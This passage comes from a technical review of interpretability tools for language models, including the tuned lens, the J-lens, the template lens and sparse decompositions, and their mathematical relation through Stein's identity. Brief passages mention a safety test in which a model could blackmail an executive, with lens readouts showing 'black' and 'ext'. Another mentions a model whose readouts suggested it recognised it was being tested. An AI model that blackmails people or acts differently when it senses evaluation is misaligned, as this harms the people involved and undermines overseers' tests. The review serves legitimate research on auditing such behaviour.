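| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Multiple-choice answer | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |

Using only the regions' centres, without the axes, hardly changed accuracy on the three geographical attributes but reduced accuracy on the multiple-choice task from 80% to 39%. Moving an activation towards a region's centre steered the model's text better in most settings than adding an SAE feature did, though prompting the model worked better than either.

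Each of these tests targets one concept at a time, which may favour the region method. An activation from an angry legal letter in French encodes several independent concepts. An SAE can list them separately, but the region method needs either a region for that combination or axes that happen to separate the concepts.

### Finding concepts nobody looked for

The main argument for dictionaries is that they can reveal concepts no one thought to label. Korznikov and colleagues note that early SAEs on small language models found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. But a researcher who already has labelled examples will often do better with a probe, and one interested in particular words can use a lens.

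Many of the failures described above matter less for this purpose. A feature found in only one run can still be a useful lead. Someone can collect examples of the apparent concept, train a probe on them, and test whether the model uses the concept. Training several SAEs will produce more leads. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that a dictionary built from the most reproducible features of many runs can reconstruct activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide the activation space, not as a complete inventory of what the model represents.

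Rare concepts are the harder problem. In the artificial data, the directions that SAEs missed were mostly rare, because rarely active directions contribute little to the average reconstruction error. An unusual concept that nobody has thought to label may well be rare in the training text too, so its absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

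## When do analytic and learned directions agree?

The J-lens and the tuned lens each use one matrix per layer. The J-lens computes its matrix by averaging derivatives, while the tuned lens fits its matrix to data. For Gaussian activations, averaging derivatives gives the same matrix as a least-squares fit. A short calculation shows why, and what can make the two matrices differ.

### The tuned lens

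In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues set out to fix the logit lens, which works badly on some models. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it consistently gave some tokens too much probability and others too little, and at most layers its average distribution differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the average predictions of a small Pythia model and one 75 times larger differ by 0.0068 bits.

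They made two corrections. The later layers' additions, which the logit lens ignores, may be far from zero even on average, so the tuned lens adds a learned constant, b. Activations at different layers also vary along different directions, and the mismatch grows with the number of layers between them. The tuned lens therefore includes a learned matrix, A:

tuned-lens scores at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

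Training adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction at the same position. Because the target is the model's own output, not the true next word, learning facts about text that the model hasn't learned would not lower the loss. Belrose and colleagues initialised A as the identity matrix, so the untrained lens was a logit lens, and trained on about 66 million tokens per layer. The trained lens predicted the model's output much better than the logit lens did.

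Least squares is easier to compare with a Jacobian. If y is the final activation, the matrix that best predicts y from h, allowing for a constant, is

W* = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The tuned lens minimises a different error, but it also learns from how activations and outputs vary together, so the main conclusions about W* should apply to it too.

### Stein's identity

Suppose an activation has a single entry x with probability density p(x), and the remaining layers compute f(x). The average derivative is the integral of f′(x)p(x), and four steps connect it to the least-squares slope:

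1. Integrate by parts. If f(x)p(x) goes to zero at both ends, the average derivative equals −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx.
2. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², p′(x) = −p(x) · (x − μ)/σ².
3. Substituting gives (1/σ²) ∫ f(x)(x − μ) p(x) dx.
4. The integral is the covariance of f(x) and x. Dividing a covariance by the variance of x gives the least-squares slope.

This is *Stein's identity*. Yan and colleagues treat the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear readout because, in the matrix version of the identity, the average Jacobian equals W*.

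The function f(x) = x³ shows what happens with other distributions. Its derivative is 3x², so the average derivative is three times the mean of x². The least-squares slope is the mean of x⁴ divided by the mean of x².

| Distribution of x | Average derivative | Least-squares slope |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 3 | 3 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1 | 0.6 |
| Laplace with variance 1 | 3 | 6 |

Both columns are weighted averages of the local slope, 3x², which is largest far from zero. The average derivative weights each point by how often it occurs. For the uniform distribution, least squares gives extra weight to points near the middle, so its slope is lower. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so least squares gives extra weight to the extremes and its slope is higher. If f were a straight line, the local slope would be the same everywhere and the two columns would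 agree for any distribution.

Transformer activations can have heavy tails, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Ostrow and colleagues object to Yan and colleagues' use of the Gaussian identity for this reason.

### Curvature and non-Gaussian inputs

Yan and colleagues derive two error terms for real networks, the first of which comes from curvature. When x is standard normal, the average derivative and the fitted slope of x³ are both 3, but the line 3x leaves 40% of the variance in x³ unexplained. The two methods can therefore produce the same matrix even when it describes the network poorly.

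Their second term is the gap between the matrices:

W* − average Jacobian = average of (f(h) − mean output) · r(h)ᵀ

Here r(h) is the difference between the gradient of log p(h) and the corresponding gradient for a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. It is zero everywhere if the activations are Gaussian. For the Laplace example the formula gives 3, which is the difference between 6 and 3. The formula doesn't apply to the uniform example, because that density doesn't fall to zero at its edges, so step 1 fails.

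Yan and colleagues add the squares of the two terms to get an overall error. That sum is correct only if the activations' entries are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Otherwise, the error has to weight the gap between the matrices more heavily in directions where the activations vary more.

Yan and colleagues estimated both errors at each layer of Qwen3-8B and found that they shrank towards the output, as did the measured overall error. They take this as support for their theory and as an explanation for why the J-lens is noisy in early layers. However, almost any account would predict the trend, since fewer layers remain to bend or mix the activation. The explanation also assumes that a good lens should resemble the best linear predictor of the output. The tuned lens comes much closer to that standard but is worse at showing intermediate concepts.

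### What other positions contribute

The two methods can disagree even when everything is linear and Gaussian. Suppose the final activation is

y = h + c

where attention brings c from other token positions. The same text produces h and c, so they are usually correlated. Suppose that c averages 0.8h.

The J-lens takes the derivative with respect to h while holding the layer's activations at other positions fixed. Increasing h by 1 increases y by 1, so the Jacobian is 1. A regression compares different texts. In texts where h is higher by 1, c is higher by 0.8 on average, so the slope is 1.8. More data would not close this gap, because 1.8 is the best slope for predicting y from h.

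The extra 0.8 can change which word a lens ranks first. Let h be the strength of "spider" at the current position, and suppose it adds h to the score for "spider" and nothing to the score for "eight". Other positions add 1.5h to the score for "eight" on average in the fitting corpus. The Jacobian gives "spider" a score of h and "eight" a score of 0. The regression gives them h and 1.5h, so it ranks "eight" first, even in a prompt where other positions add nothing.

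This would explain what Gurnee and colleagues saw when they compared the lenses on a question about the colour of a planet. The J-lens showed "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some readouts. On other prompts, the tuned lens ranked the next letter of a protein sequence or a blank space first, while the J-lens showed concepts related to the task.

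The tuned lens may have shown the early "red" before the model had found the answer. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens picks up what kind of token is coming and then shows the most likely token of that kind. In the equation, h indicates that a colour is coming, and c supplies the particular colour. A fitted map replaces c with its average given h, which leans towards common colours. A prompt whose answer is a rare colour would help to distinguish a guess of this kind from an answer the model had found.

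The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of c, because the lenses differ in other ways too. The tuned lens targets only the next token, while the J-lens also includes effects on later positions. A fairer test would fit a least-squares map to the same final activations that the J-lens uses, averaged over the same positions.

Belrose and colleagues also have causal evidence for the tuned lens. When they removed the directions that most influenced the lens from the model's activations, the removals tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. This doesn't rule out skipping ahead, because removing "spider" would change both the model's answer and the lens's readout even if the lens labelled that direction "eight". Belrose and colleagues wanted to follow the model's prediction from layer to layer, so an early answer was a problem only if it made the model seem to have settled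 on a prediction sooner than it had.

### Does Stein's identity cover this case?

Yan and colleagues' proof does not cover a correlated c, because it defines the output as a function f(h) of the activation at one position. In the example, the output also depends on c.

If we define f(h) as the average output for a given h, which is 1.8h, then Stein's identity holds, with 1.8 on both sides. But the backward pass computes the derivative of the network, which is 1, rather than the derivative of that average.

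The identity also applies to h and c together if they are jointly Gaussian and neither determines the other. The average Jacobian then equals the coefficients from a regression on both, which are 1 for h and 1 for c. For a real model, such a regression would need the activations at every position, or 327,680 inputs for 128 tokens with 2,560 entries per activation. Differentiation holds the other positions fixed without estimating their effects.

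If c is independent of h, the original proof works, because the identity holds separately for each value of c. Independence is unlikely in a language model, because the activations at different positions depend on many of the same words.

### Does it matter that the change is small?

In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda gives a different reason for preferring Jacobians to regression. When a model is thinking about basketball, later layers compute related concepts, and a regression captures those as well. A Jacobian measures the effect of thinking about basketball infinitesimally more, which is too small a change to alter what the nonlinearities do. Nanda argues that the Jacobian therefore shows only what the activation already contains.

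Stein's identity is a counterexample to the general form of this argument. If the output depends only on the activation h, and h is Gaussian, then the average derivative of the output with respect to h equals the slope from regressing the output on h. For example, the derivative of x³ is 0 at zero, but its average is 3 when x is standard normal, because the average includes the steeper slopes away from zero. A lens that averages derivatives over many activations therefore captures some of the effect of later processing, even though each derivative describes only a tiny change.

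The average derivative and the regression slope can differ when activations are not Gaussian, as when a concept is either clearly present or clearly absent. Suppose a later layer retrieves a fact about basketball when the concept's strength passes 2, so that its output rises steeply from 0 to 1 around that point. Half the activations in the fitting corpus have strength 0 and half have strength 4. None is near 2, so the average derivative is almost 0. The regression slope is 1 / 4 = 0.25, because the output differs by 1 between two groups whose strengths differ by 4. If the strengths were Gaussian, some would fall near 2, where the output rises steeply, and the average derivative would be larger.

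A concept that is usually absent but sometimes strong fits this two-group pattern better than it fits a Gaussian, so Nanda's argument may describe many real cases. But the argument depends on the gap between the two groups, which Gaussian inputs don't have.

If y = h + c, raising h by 10 while holding c fixed raises y by 10, so a large intervention gives the same slope of 1 as a small one. Nanda is right that regression picks up correlated concepts. The J-lens avoids correlated concepts from other positions because it changes one activation and leaves the others alone.

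### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues also built a learned lens for whole words, the *template lens*, mainly to read words that span several tokens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that end just before the word would naturally appear. They ran the model on the passages and averaged the activations at the last position. If μ_w is the average for the word w, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, the direction for w is

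t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable. Apart from λ, this is the linear discriminant formula used for probes, with "the model is about to output w" as the concept.

Stein's identity connects this direction to the J-lens. Let g(h) be the probability that the next word is w. For Gaussian activations,

average gradient of g = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(h)(h − μ)

The average on the right weights each activation by the chance that w comes next. It equals the overall frequency of w multiplied by (μ_w − μ), so the average gradient points along the template direction and the frequency changes only its length. For a single-token word, the average gradient is also close to a J-lens vector, although the J-lens differentiates the final activation instead of a probability.

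Gurnee and colleagues note that the assumptions don't hold exactly, since activations aren't Gaussian and the probability of the next word depends on more than h. The second problem also affects c. Suppose many of the passages for "eight" are about how many legs a spider has. The average activation before "eight" then contains some "spider", and so does the direction for "eight". A new activation that contains "spider" will score highly for "eight" whether or not the model has computed the number.

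The template lens sometimes shows the answer in early layers instead of an intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that including causal measurements would help. Fitting a lens to upcoming words also doesn't guarantee good predictions. When they applied the template lens to the final layer on a set of conversations, its top ten words included the model's next word only 67% of the time.

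### Changes that never occur in the data

Analytic and learned directions can also disagree because real activations don't vary freely in every direction. In an extreme case, an activation has two entries that are always equal, (x, x). One network could compute the first entry, another the second, and a third twice the first minus the second. All three output x for every activation that occurs, but their Jacobians are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). A regression uses only the activations and outputs, so it must return the same map for all three. With a small penalty on large weights, that map is approximately (0.5, 0.5).

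Stein's identity doesn't apply when one entry of the activation vector determines another, because it needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, which doesn't exist in that case. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general problem by treating the activations as a curved surface inside a much larger space. It splits each Jacobian into a part for changes along the surface and a part for changes that leave it.

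The model's behaviour on real activations determines the first part. If activations are sums of perpendicular concept directions, and the strengths follow the positive half of a Gaussian, this part sends a concept's direction to a weighted average of

output with the concept present − output with the concept removed

Here too, averaging tiny changes gives the effect of a large one. The second part depends on how the network would respond to activations it never produces. Two networks can behave identically on all real activations and still differ in this part, so ordinary data cannot determine it.

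Mackey and colleagues built separate lenses from the two parts for three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The lens for changes along the surface was substantially worse than the full J-lens at finding known concepts, because in the middle and late layers its Jacobians increasingly cancelled out when averaged. Much of the useful information came from the other part, although they had expected the part along the surface to carry most of it.

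That result depends on an estimate of which directions lie along the surface. The researchers started from groups of neighbouring token vectors and used derivatives to follow them through the layers. The method recovered the correct directions in a small network whose structure they knew, but the correct directions in a language model are not known, so the estimate cannot be checked against them. The researchers suggest that training favours simple functions, which would make the network's response to unfamiliar activations informative as well.

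### Agreement by depth

These differences matter more in some layers than in others. Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions that the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens give for the same token. In layers 0 to 33, the J-lens vectors were nearly perpendicular to those of the other two lenses. The logit-lens and tuned-lens directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet these two lenses produced very different readouts.

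Almost all of that difference came from the tuned lens's constant, b. When the researchers removed it, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readouts fell to nearly zero. The tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens in these layers, but b is the same for every activation, so the improvement contains no information about the prompt. The constant mostly corrects the average distribution, as Belrose and colleagues intended. If Gurnee and colleagues also began training from the identity matrix, the high cosine similarity may partly reflect that starting point.

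Between roughly layers 38 and 58, the cosine similarity between the J-lens and logit lens vectors rose from near zero to about 0.7. Their top tokens still seldom matched, and this was the range where the J-lens most often found concepts that the logit lens missed. From about layer 62 to layer 92, the readouts of these two lenses converged, while the tuned lens continued to show the final answer.

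In the last few layers, all three lenses gave nearly the same directions and the same top tokens. Little computation remains after these layers, so it makes little difference whether a lens is made by averaging or by fitting.

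## What does a ranked list of tokens say about an activation?

Researchers usually read only a lens's ten or so highest-scoring tokens. In a J-lens list, a high rank means that the activation tends to make the model output that token, immediately or later in the text. This tendency is an average over the fitting corpus, so the model may never output the token in the text being examined.

### Next words, later words and unspoken concepts

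Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", and the model counted to five. In the middle layers, the ranked list of tokens included "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the list mainly reflected the predicted next token.

A list can also contain a word the model will write much later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "the coming fight", and "fight" was already in the list at the start of that line. Other entries are intermediate results. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. The list doesn't show which entries are predictions and which are intermediate results, so the reader has to compare it with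 what the model goes on to write.

Yan and colleagues tried to trace predictions and concepts to different parts of the Jacobian. For every source position t and target position t′, they measured an *energy*, the squared size of the Jacobian between them:

E(t, t′) = ‖K(t, t′)‖²

In Qwen3-8B, a small share of the position pairs held most of the energy. Some of these pairs, which Yan and colleagues call *short horizons*, were on or near the diagonal, where t′ is close to t and the activation mainly affects the next few words. Other strong pairs, which they call *sparse concepts*, involved a position that influenced many later positions or was influenced by many earlier ones.

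They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and measured its concept recall and next-token score. Concept recall is the number of layer and position combinations at which a known intermediate concept is among the top ten tokens. The next-token score is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the output, at which the top token is the true next token. Both are averages over six tasks.

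| Position pairs kept | Concept recall | Next-token score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Diagonal only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| All except the diagonal | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Keeping the strongest 20% made concepts visible in more places, which doesn't necessarily mean it found more concepts. The effect varied by task, with recall rising from 40.07 to 48.40 on multilingual prompts but falling slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35, on questions that require two steps of reasoning.

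The attempt to separate the two kinds of reading failed. Removing the diagonal hurt both next-token prediction and concept recall, although it should have hurt only the first. The diagonal alone kept more than 90% of the concept recall, possibly because the residual stream also carries a concept forward at its own position, so the diagonal includes it. "Short horizon" and "sparse concept" are therefore useful descriptions of the entries in a list, but they don't yet correspond to parts of the lens that can be switched on and off separately.

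### What the order leaves out

A token's rank doesn't measure how strongly its concept is present. Because of the normalisation, doubling the activation would change neither the list nor the probabilities. Every activation also has a top ten, even in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found the lists mostly uninterpretable. They measured strength by the cosine similarity between the activation and a concept's J-lens vector. When the similarity was low, swapping the concept for another was less likely to change the model's answer as intended.

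A token's score also depends on the length of its vector. An inner product is the product of two lengths and a cosine, so a token with a long vector gets more extreme scores in both directions. Suppose a token's score on unrelated activations is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a score of 4 is enough to enter the top ten. The token would enter the top ten for about one in 32,000 of these activations. If its vector were 25% longer, it would do so for about one in 1,500.

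*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens with a low probability of appearing in the output tend to have longer rows in W_U. In the logit lens, length should therefore favour obscure tokens, so it is unlikely to explain why English words appear so often in these lists. This may not hold in the J-lens, where the Jacobian can stretch some rows more than others.

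Common tokens get into lists for another reason. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top token in early layers is usually one of the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) found a similar pattern in the final predictions of five models, using three sets of 50,000 short texts. For every model and set, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations for more than 10,000 of the texts. These *hubs* were tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break.

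Pythia's top prediction was correct more often when it was a hub (39% on one of the sets) than when it was another token (28%). But a token that appears in a fifth of all lists reveals little about any one activation. One possible correction is to remove the directions that many rows of W_U share. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) removes the one, four or eight leading singular directions of W_U when listing the tokens that a neuron promotes, and compares the results with the uncorrected list.

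Several entries may also stand for the same concept. When Sonnet 4.5 silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, "forty" appeared alongside 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". The other numbers may reflect uncertainty about the count, or they may score well only because their vectors resemble the one for "forty".

Finally, a list doesn't show how its entries relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a passage about a spider's eight legs or one about eight spiders climbing table legs. Similarly, the parts of a name that spans several tokens appear as separate entries.

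### Ranking and sparse decomposition

*Sparse decomposition* handles near-duplicates by finding the few J-lens vectors whose positively weighted sum best approximates the activation. Gurnee and colleagues used *gradient pursuit*, which picks the vector that best matches the activation, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats the search on the part of the activation that remains unexplained.

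In a three-dimensional example, the vectors for "spider", "spiders" and "web" are (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0, 0, 1). An activation with "spider" at strength 2 and "web" at strength 1 is (2, 0, 1). Ranking by inner product gives "spider" 2, "spiders" 1.8 and "web" 1, so the top two tokens are two forms of one word. A decomposition also picks "spider" first, but subtracting the "spider" component leaves (0, 0, 1), which matches "web" and has an inner product of 0 with "spiders".

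The decomposition isn't unique, because there are more vectors than dimensions and many combinations can give the same total. It also leaves most of the activation unexplained. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10% of the variance at any layer.

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) read the same directions both ways. They computed a separate "assistant axis" of Qwen3-32B for each of 31 languages. Each axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average when it plays other characters.

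Decomposition gave more consistent results than ranking. In 30 languages, the first vector it chose represented one of five plural nouns for things someone might offer or prescribe: "recommendations" in 15, "policies" in 11, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in the other four. Ranking put "activities" first in 13 languages, but in four others the top token was the letter "s", a comma or an invisible hyphen. The logit lens gave nothing interpretable in any language.

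Removing near-duplicates can't explain this difference, because it affects only the choices after the first. If both methods had used the same vectors, the decomposition's first choice would have been the top-ranked token, but the two differed in 27 of the 31 languages. The most likely reason is that the decomposition scaled the vectors to equal length and the ranking did not. If so, this is a real case of long vectors distorting a ranked list.

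The later choices were less tidy. For English, "recommendations" was followed by a bracket with a colon, a line break, "Activities" and a Chinese character. A ranking also includes the lowest-scoring tokens, which a decomposition with positive weights ignores unless someone runs it on the reversed direction. Among these, Yoo and colleagues found Chinese literary words such as "eternal", which suit role-playing, but also the German word "Erotische", which was in the bottom ten for 28 languages. A token could recur this widely because the axes have something in common or because its vector produces extreme scores, and we can't tell which from the list alone.

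### Splitting the score of a single token

Both methods treat the token as the smallest unit, but one token can have several meanings. W_U has a single row for "bug", so a high score could come from software, insects or both. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, split such scores by training a sparse autoencoder on the rows of W_U instead of on activations. It approximates each row as the average row plus a sum of up to 256 shared features:

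row for token v ≈ average row + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Every token v uses the same directions d with its own weights z. A lens computes a token's score by multiplying the token's row by the transformed activation, so each feature contributes its weight times the inner product of d with that activation. The method also gives the part of the score that the approximation misses.

Suppose the row for "bug" has a weight of 3 on a software feature and 2 on an insect feature. In a text about programming, the activation's inner products with those features are 4 and 0.5, so they contribute 12 and 1 to the token's score. In a text about gardening, the inner products are 0.5 and 4, and the contributions are 1.5 and 8. "Bug" might top both lists, mainly because of the software feature in the first text and the insect feature in the second.

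When Qwen3.5-2B processed "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The features contributed 20.43 to that difference, and the top ones were about software defects.

He and colleagues tested the approximation on 8,009 differences between scores in six models. It favoured the correct token 92.6% of the time, with a median error of 10.1%. Depending on the model, 71.6% to 81.2% of the reconstructed differences had the right sign and an error below half the true value. This was 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points better than the strongest simpler method.

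A stricter test replaced all of W_U with its approximation. The model's top token stayed the same for about 90% of activations in Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, but for only 33% in Gemma-4-E2B, even though the approximation explained 83% of the variance in the rows of Gemma's W_U. The method therefore needs checking on each model before use.

The features separate word senses. For each sense of an ambiguous word, the researchers chose the eight features that best distinguished it in training texts, then used them to classify new texts. Accuracy was 89.9% on Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 40.8% when they chose the features using shuffled labels. A classifier that used the whole activation reached 95.8%. However, the explanations are long. In Qwen3.5-2B, 76 features were typically needed to cover 80% of the total contributions to a score.

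### The fitting corpus changes the list

He and colleagues built this method partly to investigate a problem with fitted lenses. They computed J-lenses for the same model from 100 English texts and from 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens ranked "London" first, while the Chinese lens ranked 伦敦 ("London" in Chinese) first.

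The table shows the share of prompts on which two lenses had different top tokens. The four layers were 22, 26, 28 and 31 in Ministral-3-8B, and 21, 24, 26 and 29 in Qwen3.5-9B. A *ridge lens* is a learned lens, related to the tuned lens, whose matrix is fitted by least squares with a penalty on large weights.

| Model | Lenses compared | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Fourth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
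| Ministral | English and Chinese J-lenses | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral | Two English J-lenses | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral | Two Chinese J-lenses | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese J-lenses | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen | English and German J-lenses | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen | English and Chinese ridge lenses | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Qwen | English J-lens and English ridge lens | 92% | 62% | 49% | 49% |

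The comparisons within a language rule out chance differences between small samples of text as the main cause of the disagreement on Ministral. Qwen had no such control, but using 300 texts per lens instead of 100 made little difference there, and disagreement between the English and German lenses at the first layer rose to 87%. German and English share an alphabet, so a change of script can't be the whole explanation. The last row shows that the choice of method can matter as much as the language.

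We should expect this from an average Jacobian. Strengthening the concept of London makes the word "London" more likely in English text, and should make 伦敦 more likely in Chinese text. A list therefore shows which tokens the activation would make the model more likely to produce in texts like those in the fitting corpus.

The lenses' outputs matched more often in meaning than in wording. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and German lenses had different top tokens on 50% of prompts, but the same feature of W_U contributed most to both top scores on 81%. He and colleagues found that when the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens, the largest feature still matched in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. Agreement was weaker in the earliest layer they tested, where the English and Chinese lenses for Qwen shared their largest feature on only 26% of prompts.

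### Do models think in English?

The idea that multilingual models work partly in English is older than the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues found new evidence for it when they asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), but the middle layers also showed the English words "big" and "bigger". When the researchers swapped these for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). They concluded that the model "in some sense" thinks in English.

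The English words in the list are weak evidence, because a lens fitted on Chinese text might have shown Chinese words for the same activation. On 39 of the 80 prompts that He and colleagues gave Qwen, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. These splits were less frequent when each lens was fitted on 300 texts, and they disappeared for digits and proper nouns that both languages write the same way.

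The swap is better evidence, but it shows only that the model used a direction the lens labelled "big". A Chinese lens might have labelled almost the same direction 大, and the same experiment would then have suggested that the model thinks in Chinese. A more informative test would be to build one lens from each language, swap the English pair of words and then the Chinese pair at the same layers, and compare the effects on the answer.

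The logit lens has no fitting corpus, so this objection doesn't apply to it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used it to track the probability a model gave to different languages across its layers. When the target language was Norwegian Nynorsk, English function words rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. For Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 10% until layer 23 and reached 97% at layer 33. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, gave mostly the same results for when each language appeared. The paper concludes that the middle layers default to English and other well-resourced languages in the Latin script.

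That result concerns the language in which the model is preparing to write. A model could default to English output and still work out the content in a form that belongs to no language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that logit lens readings shifted to English tokens earlier in Qwen-3 than in Swallow and CAT-Thinking, and described its readings as suggestive rather than causal. The evidence suggests that the middle layers of several models lean towards English words, but it doesn't show that the models reason in English.

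### How to read a list

A reader who searches enough lists will find almost any word by chance. Applying a lens at 25 layers to a prompt of 100 tokens produces 2,500 lists. With a vocabulary of 128,256, any given token would reach the top 100 in about two of those lists if ranks were random. A reader who accepts any of ten related words as confirmation would then expect about twenty hits.

The remedy is to choose the words and layers beforehand and compare the result with a control. *Silent Dissent* (2026) did this to check whether AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise. It measured how often an entity from that premise reached the top 100 tokens, subtracted the rate for a control entity, and averaged the difference over a preregistered range of layers.

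The control should also match the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the copying test that had produced "orange" in the middle of "crookedly" with two controls, one with no instruction and one with an instruction to ignore the concept. The concept almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared more often when they told the model to ignore it, and most often when they told the model to think about it. A word can therefore be in a list just because the prompt mentioned it.

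Reading several positions helps avoid concluding that a concept is absent just because it is missing at one position. Counting the positions at which a word appears is also more informative than showing only the best one. In another of their tests, the model read a passage that called for an adjective next. The word "adjective" appeared at none of the passage's positions when the model had to supply the next word, but related words appeared at three when it had to name the part of speech. The model chose an adjective in the first case too, so it must have had the information in some form.

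Using several lenses is better than using one if they differ in ways that matter. Comparing against the logit lens helps check for effects of the fitting corpus, and comparing against a second J-lens fitted on different text helps check how much the labels depend on the first text. *Silent Dissent* used both the logit lens and the J-lens. For Gemma, it also fitted a new J-lens to the instruction-tuned model it was studying, because the public one came from the base model. Agreement between lenses is not fully independent evidence, because they all end with the same W_U.

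The choice of corpus could also matter for safety audits. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in lists from a model undergoing a safety test, and took them as signs that the model recognised the test. To see whether such conclusions depend on the corpus, He and colleagues propose fitting lenses on texts that differ in how often they discuss oversight, then applying them to the same activations.

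## How can concepts without a single-token name be read?

A lens can give a concept's full name only if that name is a single token. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model working as an email assistant learns of an executive's affair and could use it for blackmail. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a transcript of this test, the top entries included "black" and "ext", presumably the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion". On a question whose unstated intermediate step was photosynthesis, the closest J-lens entry was "phot". Someone who knows the prompt can guess the rest, but "black" could also be the start of "black hole".

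### Why the gradient is hard to define

A J-lens vector gives the change to an activation that raises one token's score. The natural equivalent for a longer word would be the change that raises the probability of the whole word. If "photosynthesis" consists of "phot" and "osynthesis", that probability is

P("phot") × P("osynthesis" after "phot")

The model computes the first factor at every position of every text. It computes the second only where "phot" is already in the text, and "phot" almost never appears in a thousand ordinary prompts. Researchers would have to add "phot" to each prompt, run the model again and differentiate the new result, then repeat this for every other word. By contrast, a single averaged Jacobian works for every token in the vocabulary.

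Summing or averaging the fragments' vectors takes less compute, but it loses their order. As Gong, Huang and Wang point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that averaging the J-lens scores of a word's tokens didn't help recover longer words.

### One direction per word

The template lens avoids this problem by averaging activations recorded just before a word would appear, so it doesn't matter how many tokens the word has. In the two examples above, it found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis".

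Gurnee and colleagues tested both lenses on 126 questions with unstated intermediate concepts of one to four tokens. The J-lens often ranked single-token concepts in its top ten, but its success rate fell sharply as the concepts got longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length. The same pattern appeared when they swapped concepts in 112 pairs, 59 of them longer than one token, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. For example, the model gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as Russian. It answered "German" after they swapped the template directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, but not after they swapped the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth".

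Neither lens was clearly better for single-token concepts. The template lens was slightly worse at reading them and somewhat better at swapping them, but on an older set of 50 questions the order was reversed.

The template lens can find only words already on its list, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. The list of about 12,700 words therefore took millions of runs, and a list of useful phrases would be far longer. Some words ranked highly on many transcripts where they had no apparent relevance, so the researchers deleted them from the list. The lens also often misses the model's next word, even at the final layer, where that word should be easiest to read.

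### Letting the model complete the name

Gong and colleagues use the fragments in a J-lens list as clues. One of their prompts has Llama-3.1-8B name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole", but the J-lens shows only "black", in eighth place. Their method, the *Concept Lens*, gets from there to "black hole" in three steps:

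1. Give the model the original prompt and one of the high-ranking tokens, and let it complete the token into a concept. "Black" might become "black hole".
2. Put this candidate into a fixed text that tells the model to remember it and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The activations during the sentence about Paris, minus their usual values, give a vector for the candidate.
3. Use the J-lens matrices to compare that vector with the original activation, and rank the candidates together with ordinary tokens.

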